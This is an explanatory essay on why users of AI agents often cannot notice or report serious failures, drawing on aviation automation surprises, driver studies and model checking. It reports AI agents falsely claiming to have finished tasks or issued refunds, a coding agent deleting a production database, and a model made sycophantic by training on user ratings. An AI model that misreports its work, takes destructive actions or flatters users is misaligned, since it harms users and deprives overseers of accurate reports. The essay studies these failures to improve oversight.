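# Why users of new AI agents often cannot report the failures that matter

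## What must a user do before a failure report can help anyone?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by taking actions, such as editing files or sending messages, on a user's behalf. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) paraphrases a Reddit post by a user whose agent had reported a job as done. The user discovered only later that in one of 15 files the agent had defined a function that nothing ever called.

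Whether the programmer finds the missing edit depends a good deal on what she expects. People who use a machine predict its next action from a mental model, which is their picture of what it does, when and why. Her model may simply be that the agent has done whatever it says it has done, in which case she has no reason to open the files.

A machine is harder to predict when it has modes, which are states that determine how it responds to the same input. An airliner's flight management system, for instance, behaves differently in cruise, in descent and on landing. Suppose the agent writes directly to ordinary files, but in a protected folder it only drafts changes and waits for approval. The fifteenth file is in the protected folder. If the programmer thinks the agent is writing when it is drafting, she is experiencing mode confusion, which means mistaking which mode a machine is in or misunderstanding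 what a mode does.

An automation surprise occurs when an operator notices automation doing something unexpected. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) examines these surprises in airline cockpits. It reports that crews usually discovered their misunderstanding from the aircraft's behavior, such as flying through its target altitude without levelling off, and seldom from the displays that showed what the automation was doing. The risk was greatest when the automation acted without an instruction immediately beforehand, the crew's mental model had gaps, and feedback about the automation's activities was weak. The fifteen-file job has all three features. The agent chooses its own steps, the programmer doesn't know about the protected folder, and her only feedback is a cheerful closing message.

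The user may never notice anything surprising, because some failures are silent. A visible failure produces a sign such as an error message, a failed test or an obviously wrong result, while a silent failure produces no sign that a user would ordinarily see. The same missing edit can cause either kind. If the program crashes on its next run, the failure is visible, but if the unedited file holds a routine that runs once a year, the failure may stay silent for months.

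When AI agents fail, they often claim to have succeeded. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined 9,876 recorded runs in which an agent served a simulated customer and a program then checked the outcome. An agent might announce a $686 refund when the database had no record of it. Agents ended 45% of failed airline runs and 47% of failed retail runs by claiming success. The share was 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result, but one such setting is not enough to prove that checking made the difference. Most runs succeeded, and about 6% of all runs ended in a false claim.

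### Failures that matter, and agents that are novel

The failures that matter for oversight are severe, hard to undo, or signs of a systematic fault, such as an agent misstating what it did. Not every minor failure needs a report. For example, a user whose agent stalls can restart it and lose only some time.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) draws 695 incidents from two public databases. In one, a coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds. In another, an agent that builds web applications wrote a login check with its logic reversed, so it blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones. More than 170 applications went live with that flaw, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records. The reversed check looked like any other working code, so it was easy to overlook, unlike the deleted database.

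The missing edit to the fifteenth file belongs with these failures, even if the edit itself is trivial. An agent that reports an edit it never made may also report a payment it never sent, so a developer who learns about the missing edit can look for more serious false reports.

An agent is novel to its users when they have not yet seen its unusual behaviour, or when an update has changed it, so time spent with an agent is a poor guide to how well they know it. The programmer may have run hundreds of jobs that never touched a protected folder, and she is still a beginner when one does. Those jobs may even hurt her because, as Wang and colleagues observe, users' expectation that an agent will behave as before affects what they stop checking and how long they let it run. An update can also make an agent unfamiliar to all its users at once. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT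 that turned out to be more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to flatter and agree, and people who had used the chatbot for years were suddenly dealing with a system they did not know.

Some survey evidence suggests that unfamiliar failures are harder to notice. Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users of AI agents to read short scenarios of failures and rate, on a five-point scale, how easy each would be to notice. People who found a failure plausible but had never encountered it rated it about half a point harder to notice than people who had. This evidence is suggestive at best, because rating a written scenario is different from catching a failure at work, and people who are bad at spotting a failure are also likely to believe they have never encountered it.

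### The reporting chain

User feedback is everything users tell a developer about a system. It consists of ratings, which are scores or preferences such as a thumbs up or down, and user reports, which are complaints, corrections, bug reports and incident reports saying that something went wrong. A failure leads to a usable report only after five steps, called the reporting chain: the failure leaves a trace the user can see, and the user notices it, attributes it to the system, describes it and submits the report. In the fifteen-file job, the chain can break at any of these steps.

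If the files are on the programmer's own disk, she can find the trace by opening the fifteenth and reading the old text. Often a failure leaves less of a trace. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) reports 91 failures from an audit of 15 scientific tools that AI agents call. Of these, 52 arose in the interfaces through which programs request data from one another, and 25 in the software wrapped around those interfaces. Neither the user nor the agent had any sign of the failures, and the errors could travel on into scientific results that looked valid. The programmer would face the same problem if a storage service confirmed a save it never made. The agent would pass the confirmation on, and nothing on her screen would contradict it.

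Even when a failure leaves a trace, users have to look for it before they can report it. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, interviewed 16 people about their use of chatbots and similar assistants. One described checking the output as "more of a gut check", and another copied and pasted it when short of time. A programmer who skims the agent's summary, sees fifteen files ticked off and runs tests that don't cover the fifteenth will not notice a failure in that file.

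She may open the file a week later and find the old text, but decide that a colleague restored it, that she forgot to save, or that her instruction was unclear. In any of these cases she will not report the failure, because people do not file bug reports about what they think are their own or a colleague's mistakes. Users can also make the opposite error and blame the system for the effects of a badly worded request. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), an analysis of feedback in chatbot conversations, tries to rule out poor prompts and refusals by the model as explanations for negative feedback before blaming the quality of the answer.

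The user then has to describe what happened. A developer who reads "The agent broke my code" will look for a coding fault. The useful report is that the agent claimed to have made fifteen edits but made only fourteen. To write that, the user has to remember the claim and compare it with the files. Several people Sharma and colleagues interviewed said they struggled to put into words what was wrong. In recorded chatbot conversations, a user's only feedback may be the word "wrong".

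By this time she has probably made the fifteenth edit herself, which takes a minute. Submitting a report takes longer and brings her no obvious benefit. Some of the less experienced users in the same interviews did not know they could give feedback. Even professionals seldom give it. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) analysed nine weeks of logs from 372 developers using a coding assistant inside Google, and found a thumbs up or down on 0.6% of turns and in 2% of conversations. Those percentages include ratings of good answers, so they don't measure how likely a user is to report a failure. Other users complain elsewhere, but a post on Reddit helps the developer only if someone at the company reads it.

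Users do sometimes complete every step, and their reports can then reveal faults that would otherwise be missed. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes a ChatGPT user who wanted an Excel macro to delete certain data. The request was ambiguous, and the code removed entire rows where the user may have meant only some cells. The user ran it and wrote back, surprised and annoyed, that it had deleted all of their data. Sheahan, writing for OpenAI, judges that the fault would have been difficult to detect without that message. The loss was easy to notice and explain because it was immediate and in the user's own spreadsheet.

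When a user doesn't report a failure, the record seldom shows which step broke down. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, used an AI model to label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, and the model found a failure in 62,557 of them. In 79% of those, the user gave no overt sign of trouble. Potts and Sudhof call these failures invisible, but the figure includes both users who believed a wrong answer and users who recognised the error and left without saying so. Many users had little opportunity to object, since 63% of the conversations contained a single user message. In longer conversations, the share of failures with no overt sign of trouble fell to 50%. When the researchers gave 2,000 of the old prompts to newer models, the failure rate dropped from 41.7% to under 10%, and the labelling model again classed most of the failures as invisible.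 No user saw the new answers, so this result is little evidence of who would have complained.

### Why report counts mislead

For any given kind of failure, the chance of a usable report is the product of five conditional probabilities:

P(usable report) = P(trace) × P(notice | trace) × P(attribute | notice) × P(describe | attribute) × P(submit | describe)

The vertical bar means "given", and each term assumes that all the earlier steps succeeded, so the steps need not be independent. The product can never exceed its smallest factor. If users have a 1% chance of noticing a failure, no improvement to the feedback button will raise the total above 1%. The product can also be much smaller than any single factor. If five steps each succeed 80% of the time, only 33% of failures get through all five.

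An invented example shows how this affects a developer's view of an agent's faults. The agent sometimes stalls and sometimes claims to have finished when it has not. Each fault occurs 1,000 times.

| Invented figures | Stalling | False claim of completion |
|---|---|---|
| Failure leaves a visible trace | 100% | 50% |
| User notices it | 100% | 10% |
| User attributes it to the agent | 80% | 80% |
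| User describes it usefully | 50% | 50% |
| User submits the report | 25% | 25% |
| Chance of a usable report | 10% | 0.5% |
| Expected reports from 1,000 failures | 100 | 5 |

The developers can expect 100 reports of stalling and 5 of false claims. If they rank faults by the number of reports, stalling will look twenty times as common, although the two faults are equally common and false claims are the ones that matter. Users in this example are equally willing and articulate in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from what they could see and what they noticed.

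If developers knew that users report a fraction 0.005 of failures, they could divide the 5 reports by 0.005 to get 1,000 failures. But they cannot get that fraction from the reports alone. To estimate it, they need an independent record, which is evidence of what the system did that does not depend on the user noticing, such as a log, a flight recorder or a review of transcripts.

A lack of reports is even harder to interpret than a low count. If the agent has made 100 false claims, and each has a 99.5% chance of producing no usable report, the chance that the developers have received none is 0.995 to the power 100, or about 61%. For 100 stalls, it is about 1 in 38,000. A developer who initially thought it equally likely that the false claim had occurred 100 times or never should still see a 38% chance that it had occurred 100 times after receiving no usable reports. Nearly 600 false claims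 have to occur before the chance of receiving none falls below 5%. These figures assume that each failure has an independent chance of being reported. If the failures keep affecting the same few users, who share the same wrong mental model, the developers are even more likely to receive no usable reports.

### Finding failures and training on feedback

Developers use feedback from users for two separate purposes. The first is to find failures. Sheahan used AI models to pick out ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood worsened and to work out what, if anything, the chatbot had done wrong. These conversations were roughly twice as likely to contain breaches of OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. Sheahan used the user's mood only to direct the search, and states that it was not a target for optimisation.

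Feedback can also supply scores for training, as in OpenAI's April 2025 update, which added users' thumbs up and thumbs down as a reward signal. If the programmer doesn't notice the missing edit in her files, a search that relies on her reaction may miss it too, and training on her thumbs up would reward the false claim.

An oversight signal is information that the people responsible for a system use to find out whether it misbehaves. Aviation has the longest experience with the gap between what operators notice and what automation does. Woods and Sarter directly observed breakdowns between crews and automation in full simulated flights, but in daily operation these breakdowns appeared only occasionally and mostly without serious consequences. Airline pilots are trained professionals working with a machine of fixed design, so findings about them may not apply to people who give open-ended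 work to an AI agent. If they do apply, how far can user feedback serve as an oversight signal for the failures that matter when the agent is new to its users?

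## Why do people hold a wrong picture of a machine they use every day?

Airline pilots train on their aircraft, are checked regularly and fly for a living, yet many still misunderstand parts of the automation. Sarter and Woods (1993) brought together their studies of how pilots work with the flight management system, one of the core computers of an automated cockpit, in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*. As the previous section described, surprises are more likely when pilots have gaps in their knowledge, when the automation changes mode without a command, and when feedback is weak. Pilots may also fail to recall things they do know.

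An older generation of Boeing 737 provides examples of all four, and *Explaining Sarter & Woods' Classical Results* (Javaux, 1998) describes several of them. On these aircraft, a pilot can set the autopilot to climb at a fixed rate. If the aircraft cannot sustain that rate and its airspeed drops more than 5 knots below the selected speed, the autopilot switches to a mode that protects the speed. This seldom happens in normal flying, and some pilots do not know the rule. They also have little reason to look for the change, since they did not command it.

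People can also know how a machine works but fail to recall it when they need it. Pilots usually practise abandoning a take-off at high speed, when pulling the thrust levers back to idle also disconnects the automatic throttle. Below 64 knots the automatic throttle stays connected, and the levers creep forward again if the pilot lets go of them. A pilot who could explain this in a classroom may still pull the levers back and let go at low speed, because she has practised doing so. Psychologists call such knowledge inert. Barshi, Degani and colleagues note in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents* that a user's model of a machine also decays without repeated experience and gets worse when the user is tired.

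A good display could make up for much of this, but the 737's mode display is hard to interpret. It never shows one of the modes for changing altitude under its own name. It also sometimes shows ALT HOLD, for altitude hold, when the autopilot is in a navigation mode that has levelled off at an intermediate altitude. The pilot can tell the difference only from a separate label about engine thrust.

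Woods and Sarter regard these problems as breakdowns in coordination between crew and automation, not as a series of small independent glitches. The 737 examples fit that view, because a pilot who has never heard of a mode change most needs the display but is the least likely to check it at the right moment.

### How use simplifies the picture

One might expect years of practice to close the gaps, but Javaux argues that practice creates some of them. He wrote out 44 rules that govern when four of the 737's autopilot modes engage, disengage or stand ready. The rule for holding the current altitude is one of the simplest:

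altitude hold engages = (pilot presses the switch) AND NOT (glide slope engaged)

The glide slope mode follows a radio beam down to the runway. Pilots use altitude hold several times on a normal flight, but almost never while following the beam. The second condition, that the plane is not following the beam, is therefore met nearly every time, and pilots forget it. They remember only that pressing the switch engages altitude hold. When a pilot does try it on the beam, Javaux reports, "one sees the pilot repeatedly pushing the ALT HOLD switch". To get altitude hold at that point, the pilot has to disconnect the autopilot, turn off both flight directors (which display steering guidance), reconnect the autopilot and press the switch again.

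Javaux attributes this to implicit learning, which is learning from repeated experience without trying to. In his account, how often a rule applies determines how firmly the pilot remembers it as a whole, so a rarely used rule fades. How often a particular condition holds when the rule applies determines whether the pilot remembers that condition, so a pilot can use a rule on every flight and still remember it incorrectly.

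People also assume that a rule they know applies in similar situations. In most of the 737's climbing modes, the autopilot levels off by itself as the aircraft nears the selected altitude. Pilots tend to expect the same after a go-around, when they abandon a landing and climb away. But with both autopilots connected, the aircraft then levels off by itself only if the selected altitude was more than 1,000 feet above it when the go-around began and the stabiliser on the tail is in a suitable position. If either condition fails, the aircraft climbs through the selected altitude. Both conditions usually hold, and go-arounds are rare, so pilots get few chances to discover that either matters.

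A user can rely on a simplified rule for a long time without meeting an exception. Suppose, for illustration, that each use has an independent 1 in 500 chance of meeting one. The chance that a user has not met it is about 67% after 200 uses (0.998 to the power 200) and still 14% after 1,000. Likewise, each job the programmer runs outside the protected folder confirms her belief that the agent writes directly to files.

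Javaux's account explains most of the difficulties instructors and earlier researchers had reported, and instructors later confirmed some difficulties it predicted. He calls the results preliminary. His frequencies come from instructors' estimates, and he did not test what individual pilots remembered, so the cockpit evidence is better at showing that the mechanism is plausible than at showing how strong it is.

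### What drivers forget about cruise control

Experiments with drivers come closer to measuring the effect. Adaptive cruise control holds a car at a set speed and slows it to keep a distance from the vehicle ahead. A typical system's sensors may miss a stopped car or a motorcycle at the side of the lane. A 2013 simulator study by Beggiato and Krems varied what drivers were told about these limits. Beggiato's doctoral thesis, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes when interacting with in-vehicle automation*, describes the design.

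The 51 participants formed three matched groups of 17. One group read a correct description of the system, another read a description that left out its problems, and the third read a description that included problems the system did not have. Everyone then drove the same 56 km of motorway with the same system three times within six weeks.

The three groups' mental models converged on the correctly informed group's model. Drivers who had read the idealised description learned about the omitted problems by experiencing them, and their trust in the system fell steadily as they did. Trust grew in the other two groups. Problems that drivers had read about but never experienced tended to disappear from their mental models.

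The change also affected where drivers put their attention. Throughout each drive they worked on a visual task unrelated to driving, and Beggiato treated a slower pace on it as a sign that the driver expected trouble. Correctly informed drivers slowed down on the task in situations the system might not handle. Drivers who had not been warned did so only after their first bad encounter. When drivers expected a problem that never came, their wariness had already declined by the second drive.

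In the simulator, this forgetting was partly a success, because the limits that the third group forgot were false. But a driver cannot tell a false limit from one she has not met yet. Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues (2015), in *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, found the same forgetting on real roads. Fifteen drivers read about the limits in the owner's manual and then drove the same route ten times over two months. Their learning and trust levelled off after the fifth drive, at about 185 km or three and a half hours, but they tended to forget limits they had not experienced. Beggiato and colleagues recommend reminding drivers of the limits periodically.

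Ordinary ownership can instead improve people's understanding of a machine. Carney, Gaspar and colleagues (2022), in *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers' Mental Models*, followed 39 people who had just bought their first car with adaptive cruise control. Over six months, their scores on a test about the system improved, mainly because they came to understand its limits better. These owners drove wherever they needed to go, so they probably met more varied situations than people repeating one route. They also took the same test up to six times and were asked each week whether the car had done anything they didn't understand, which may have kept them thinking about the system's limits.

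At the end of the six months, most of the owners drove in a simulator that presented situations beyond the system's abilities, and their test scores did not predict how they responded. Carney and colleagues describe an earlier simulator study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, which compared two groups chosen and trained to differ sharply in how well they understood the system, with 93% and 66% accuracy on a test of this kind. The drivers with the poorer understanding were slower to react or less likely to react at all. A large gap in understanding therefore seems to affect what drivers do, while the smaller differences among ordinary owners may not. Together, the driving studies suggest that experience corrects the parts of a driver's mental model that come up in use, while the other parts fade.

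### Why people do not notice the gaps

People are poor judges of how well they understand everyday devices, so they may not realise what they have forgotten and need to look up. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked participants to rate their understanding of devices such as zips, locks and flush toilets. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices worked and rated themselves again. Their ratings dropped. In similar exercises with facts, procedures and film plots, ratings dropped much less or not at all, so general overconfidence cannot fully explain the result. Rozenblit and Keil called the effect the illusion of explanatory depth.

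Everyday use seldom shows people that they don't understand a machine, because a person can work a lock for decades without having to explain it. Professional users have more opportunity to think about their machines, yet many of them cannot explain the automation either. Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, asked airline pilots to explain events in which properly working automation had done something unexpected. The pilots generally said they knew a moderate or large amount about aircraft automation. Only eight of the 178 who gave usable answers said they knew little.

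How well the pilots could explain what the aircraft did depended heavily on the event. When an aircraft overshot the radio beam that marks the runway's centre line after a sharp turn, 83% of the pilots gave only acceptable explanations. When an aircraft missed its altitude limits during a correctly programmed descent, 21% did, and 61% gave no acceptable explanation. Mauro and colleagues point out that a pilot flying by hand would overshoot the beam for the same reasons as the autopilot. The descent, however, depends on calculations that the computer does not show.

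Neither total flight hours nor hours in automated aircraft predicted how well a pilot explained the events. These results don't measure the illusion directly, because the pilots rated their knowledge of automation in general, and some of the events may not have applied to the aircraft they flew. Pilots who found the flight management system more predictable did tend to explain its behaviour better, so their impressions were of some use. But developers will learn little about whether users understand a system from how long they have used it or how confident they feel.

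### Comparing the user's model with the machine

Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann worked out how to find such misunderstandings by calculation, as did Rushby (2002) separately in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*. They describe both the machine and the user's mental model as state machines, which are lists of the states something can be in, with rules for how each event moves it from one state to another.

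Let m be the state of the machine and u the state of the user's model. An event e may be something the user does, such as pressing a button, or something that happens in the world. It moves both at once:

(m, u) → (f(m, e), g(u, e))

Here f is the rule the machine follows and g is the rule the user believes it follows. The analyst starts with a pair that agrees and has a computer try every event in every possible order. The aim is to reach a pair in which the machine will do one thing and the user expects another. Each such pair is a potential automation surprise, and the events that led to it give designers a scenario to study. If the number of states is finite, the search can cover all of them. Computer scientists call this technique model checking.

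Rushby demonstrates this with an event that NASA researchers observed in a flight simulator. The aircraft was an MD-88, a twin-engine airliner whose autopilot has several climb modes. VERT SPD climbs at a set rate, and IAS climbs at whatever rate keeps a set airspeed. Neither stops at a particular altitude unless a separate function, altitude capture, is armed (switched on and waiting). When the aircraft nears the selected altitude, the autopilot enters another mode, ALT CAP, which levels the aircraft off smoothly. As the autopilot enters ALT CAP, it disarms altitude capture.

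A plausible pilot's model is simpler. The climb mode controls how the aircraft climbs, and altitude capture controls where it stops. Once armed, capture stays armed until the aircraft reaches the altitude or the pilot cancels it. This model leaves out ALT CAP, which seems harmless, because a pilot can treat that mode as a detail of how the aircraft levels off. The two agree as long as the following holds:

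pilot expects a level-off = (capture armed) OR (autopilot in ALT CAP)

The crew had levelled off at 2,100 feet when air traffic control told them to climb to 5,000.

| Event | Autopilot's climb mode | Capture armed? | Will it level off at 5,000 feet? | Does the pilot's model predict a level-off? | Display of armed functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captain selects 5,000 feet and a climb of about 2,000 feet a minute | VERT SPD | Yes | Yes | Yes | ALT |
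| At 4,000 feet, captain presses IAS | IAS | Yes | Yes | Yes | ALT |
| Three seconds later, autopilot begins to level off | ALT CAP | No | Yes | Yes | Blank |
| A tenth of a second later, captain turns the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet a minute | VERT SPD | No | **No** | **Yes** | Blank |

The pilot's model failed when the captain turned the wheel. A few seconds earlier, turning it would only have made the aircraft climb faster towards 5,000 feet. A tenth of a second before the turn, the autopilot disarmed capture, but the aircraft was still set to level off, as the model predicted. Turning the wheel then took the autopilot out of ALT CAP, and with capture disarmed, nothing was left to stop the climb.

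At the moment of failure, the display of armed functions was blank where it had read ALT. Rushby notes that this change was the pilot's only sign that the autopilot had become vulnerable. The captain had a tenth of a second to see it before his hand moved the wheel. Even with more time, he would have had to know what the blank meant, because the display also goes blank when the aircraft is levelling off normally.

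As the aircraft climbed through 5,000 feet, the captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." He pressed altitude hold, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet with a voice warning sounding. He had noticed the failure but described it wrongly, because altitude capture had armed and then disarmed. An engineer treating his remark as a bug report would have looked for a fault in the arming. Mauro and colleagues asked 89 of their pilots about a closely related event, in which an aircraft was already capturing one altitude and did not follow a new one. About half gave explanations that were only acceptable, and 42% gave none.

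Rushby's program found the sequence in a quarter of a second. Only three events were needed: the pilot arms capture, the aircraft nears the altitude, and the pilot selects VERT SPD. The captain's use of the IAS button was irrelevant. Rushby then tested a repair that two other researchers, Leveson and Palmer, had proposed after analysing the autopilot by hand. The repair kept capture armed until the aircraft reached its altitude. The program found that pressing altitude hold during the climb would now disarm capture without the pilot expecting it. When Rushby changed that, the program found another mismatch: the aircraft might level off even after the pilot pressed the capture button again to cancel capture. After a third change, the program found no mismatch in any reachable state.

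Rushby also tried a forgetful pilot, who sometimes misremembers whether capture is armed. He found that nothing this pilot did led to a surprise in the repaired design if a light was on exactly when capture was armed and the pilot read it before every action. Good feedback can make up for a faulty memory, but this result assumes that the pilot looks every time. Rushby says he has no idea whether his description matches the real autopilot, so the exercise demonstrates the method but does not certify the MD-88.

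### When the user has something to report

The pilot's model of the machine became wrong as soon as the captain turned the wheel, at roughly 4,100 feet. The aircraft was climbing at 4,000 feet a minute, so about 14 seconds passed before it went through 5,000 feet and its altitude contradicted his model. Until then, the blank display was the only evidence, and he could not have reported a problem unless he had read it correctly. If air traffic control had told him during those seconds to continue to 8,000 feet, he would have selected the new altitude, which arms capture again, and he would never have learned that his model had been wrong.

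Even a willing user of any machine has nothing to report until she sees it behave in a way that doesn't fit her model of it. In the fifteen-file job, the programmer gets the closing message she expects whether the agent has edited the last file or only drafted a change. Her model is wrong about what the agent does at the protected folder, but she can see the difference only by opening the file.

Sometimes paying closer attention would not help. If a machine has two states that look identical to the user but respond differently to the same action, she cannot predict the result from what she sees. Barshi and colleagues describe such a machine as completely predictable to its designer but seemingly random to its operator. Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX, where pulling back on the controls stopped some automatic nose-down movements but not others. A user in that position may well notice that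 something is wrong, but she can't build a correct model of the machine from her own experience, and her reports are likely to look inconsistent.

### Someone has to write the user's model down

The comparison requires a written account of what the user believes, and Rushby acknowledges that there is no direct way to read an operator's mental model. He instead uses a plausible model, drawn from training material or from specialists in how people use machines. This is enough to find designs likely to mislead people, which is his purpose. It does not show how many pilots hold that model, and it can miss surprises for pilots who hold a different one. It also leaves out inert knowledge, which a pilot has but fails to apply, because the modelled pilot always applies the model she has.

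Research on how people simplify rules could improve the guess. Rushby suggests starting from the model in the training material, removing the parts people rarely use, and checking the rest against the real system. For the 737's altitude hold, that would mean deleting the glide slope condition and having the computer find the approach on which the switch does nothing. He also proposes checking a model learned on one aircraft against another type, to find what pilots need to learn when they change aircraft. Before updating an AI agent, a developer could likewise compare what users learned from the old version with what the new one does.

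With an AI agent, though, the machine's behaviour is also hard to write down. Its developers can list the modes they built, such as drafting in protected folders or asking before a payment, but they have no comparable list of behaviours the agent acquired in training, such as claiming to have finished when it has not. A search over the listed modes could find the programmer's mistake about the protected folder, but not a false claim to have finished that nobody had thought to list.

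## How often do trained pilots miss what the automation is doing?

To count what pilots miss, researchers have to know what happened without relying on the pilots. In a simulator they can, because they decide in advance what the automation will do and then watch whether the pilot notices.

Sarter and Woods used this method with 20 airline pilots, each of whom flew a one-hour simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a Boeing 737-300. Fourteen already flew in automated cockpits and averaged about 1,000 hours in them. The other six were finishing their training on the aircraft. An instructor played both the second pilot and air traffic control, while an observer recorded what each pilot did.

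Fewer than six pilots had any difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern, but the pilots did much worse in unusual situations.

| Situation | Result among 20 pilots | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Abandon a take-off at 40 knots | 16 did not mention disconnecting the automatic throttle | Knowledge |
| Predict the main mode labels during take-off | 15 could not name both | Knowledge |
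| Leave the automatic approach mode to avoid other traffic | 7 knew no way, and another 7 offered at least one way that would not work | Knowledge |
| Start the final descent in approach mode | 8 skipped a necessary step, and to their surprise the aircraft did not descend | Behaviour |
| Loss of the radio beam that guides the descent | Some took several minutes to notice | Detection |

Most of these results measure what pilots knew. The experimenters asked at quiet moments what a pilot would do or expect to see, so a pilot who answered wrongly had not yet missed anything. The closest thing to a test of noticing came at about 3,000 feet, when the experimenters cut the radio beam and the beam indicator and steering bars vanished from the main flight display. Some pilots kept looking straight at that display for minutes without realising anything had gone. Sarter and Woods did not time the delays,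 so this event shows that pilots can be slow to notice but gives no rate.

Experience helped prevent some mistakes. Five of the six trainees at some point entered new instructions but forgot to switch on the mode that would carry them out, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. But the two groups differed greatly on only three of the scenario's tasks, which did not include the abandoned take-off or the lost beam.

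### Looking at the mode display without understanding it

A pilot may miss a mode because she never looks at its label, or because she looks but doesn't understand it. Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) used eye tracking to distinguish the two. In *What's it doing now?*, Mumaw (2000) describes the set-up. Ten captains and ten first officers from two American airlines, who flew only the Boeing 747-400, made a one-hour simulated flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles. The experimenters planted events that included a late runway change that deleted the take-off speeds, false mode labels, and another disappearing beam indicator. Afterwards, the pilots took a test of their mental models.

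One event concerned the start of the descent. The 747's vertical navigation has several submodes. In VNAV PTH, the aircraft follows the planned path and starts down by itself at a calculated point. In VNAV ALT, it stays at its present altitude. The experimenters put the aircraft into VNAV ALT during the cruise, when both submodes keep it level. *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, by Mumaw and Billman, gives the counts, and the last row of this table follows from them by subtraction.

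| What the pilot did before the descent point | Pilots |
|---|---|
| Made sure the aircraft was in VNAV PTH | 4 |
| Looked at the VNAV ALT label and left it | 9 |
| Did not look at the VNAV ALT label and left it | 7 |

More than half of the pilots who missed the problem had looked at the label that showed it. Many of those whose aircraft failed to descend expressed surprise and could not understand why it had not descended.

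Making pilots look more often would therefore solve only part of the problem. If the four pilots who corrected the mode all looked at the label, then four of the 13 who looked acted on it, or 31%. At that rate, about two of the other seven would have corrected the mode if they had looked, for a total of six out of 20. The remaining 14 would still have needed to know what the label meant for the next stage of the flight, and to think of it at the right moment.

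Eye tracking cannot show exactly what went wrong for the nine who looked. Mumaw and Billman point out that these pilots may not have registered which submode was active, or may have read the label correctly without knowing how that submode behaves. People can also look at a display while thinking about something else. In an experiment by Simons and Chabris, almost half of the viewers who were following one part of the action in a video failed to see a person in a gorilla suit walk through it. Conversely, pilots can pick up some information without looking directly at it, although peripheral vision works best for things that move, such as a changing altitude scale. The division into nine and seven is based on where the pilots looked, so it is only a rough guide to what they took in.

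### When the machine does nothing

In the descent event, the aircraft omitted an action the pilot expected. Omissions are probably harder to notice than unwanted actions. A dive or a throttle lever moving by itself is a change that can catch the attention of a pilot who was not expecting anything. But nothing changes when an aircraft fails to descend, so the pilot has to know when the descent is due and check at about that time. Level flight is correct a minute before the descent point and a failure a minute after it, yet most of the cockpit looks the same. The missing fifteenth edit in the programmer's files is the same kind of omission.

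The lost radio beam combined an omission with a poor display, since the main sign of the loss was that some symbols had disappeared. Sarter and Woods call this "cueing by absence" and doubt that it is a good way to signal a problem.

Unwanted actions are also hard to catch. In *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness* (Johnson and Pritchett, 1995), 12 airline pilots flew landing approaches in a simulator by setting the angle of descent. On one approach, the experimenters secretly engaged a different mode, which controls the rate of descent, and the aircraft sank steeply below its intended path. Ten of the 12 pilots did not detect the high rate of descent before the aircraft had deviated significantly.

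The Airbus A320's designers gave its automation more independence than earlier aircraft had. In *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, Sarter and Woods (2000) had pilots fly full simulated missions on the A320 to find out whether the newer design had changed the problem. Mode errors and automation surprises still occurred. Pilots also appeared to have more opportunities to intervene late, or not at all, when the automation did something undesirable. Sarter and Woods suggest that this may be because the A320's systems act more on their own and are more closely linked, so a change in one can cause changes in others.

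The A320 result does not support a simple rule that people notice what automation does and miss what it fails to do. A more independent machine takes more actions that nobody asked for, and the pilot has to notice each one, judge whether it is wanted and intervene in time. The claim that omissions are harder to notice rests more on the reasoning about change and expectation than on a measured difference.

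### A cruise ship seventeen miles off course

A simulated flight lasts about an hour, with an experimenter at hand, but a navigation fault on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* went unnoticed for more than a day. The ship, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard, then ran aground near Nantucket Island on 10 June 1995. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the voyage in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

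The ship's autopilot steered by positions from a GPS receiver. About 52 minutes after the ship left Bermuda, the receiver's antenna cable came loose. The signal recovered briefly, then was lost permanently, and the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates the present position from a known starting point, the ship's heading and its speed. The estimate did not account for wind and current, which pushed the ship steadily west. Nobody noticed the error for about 33 hours, from the final loss of signal to the grounding. (The NTSB's figure of more than 34 hours matches the whole voyage.) When it ran aground, the ship was 17 nautical miles off its intended track, having drifted an average of only half a nautical mile an hour.

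The receiver did signal the change. It chirped for one second, and from then on its small screen showed the letters DR, for dead reckoning, and SOL, meaning it had no valid satellite position. The officers knew what both meant. But the receiver was in the chart room behind the main console, and nobody had connected its external alarm, so no alarm sounded at the console where the officers kept watch. The receiver also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed the autopilot to read that mark, so the console's map kept showing the ship on its intended track. Every hour an officer read a position off the GPS receiver and plotted it on a chart, and every officer testified that he had not seen the letters.

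This was mode confusion, since the officers believed that the receiver was using satellites when it was using dead reckoning. They had some reason to. In earlier episodes of bad GPS data, the map had jumped about and the autopilot had usually sounded a loud alarm, so they had learned that GPS trouble announces itself. The alarm followed this rule:

alarm sounds if |GPS receiver's position − autopilot's own estimate| > 200 metres

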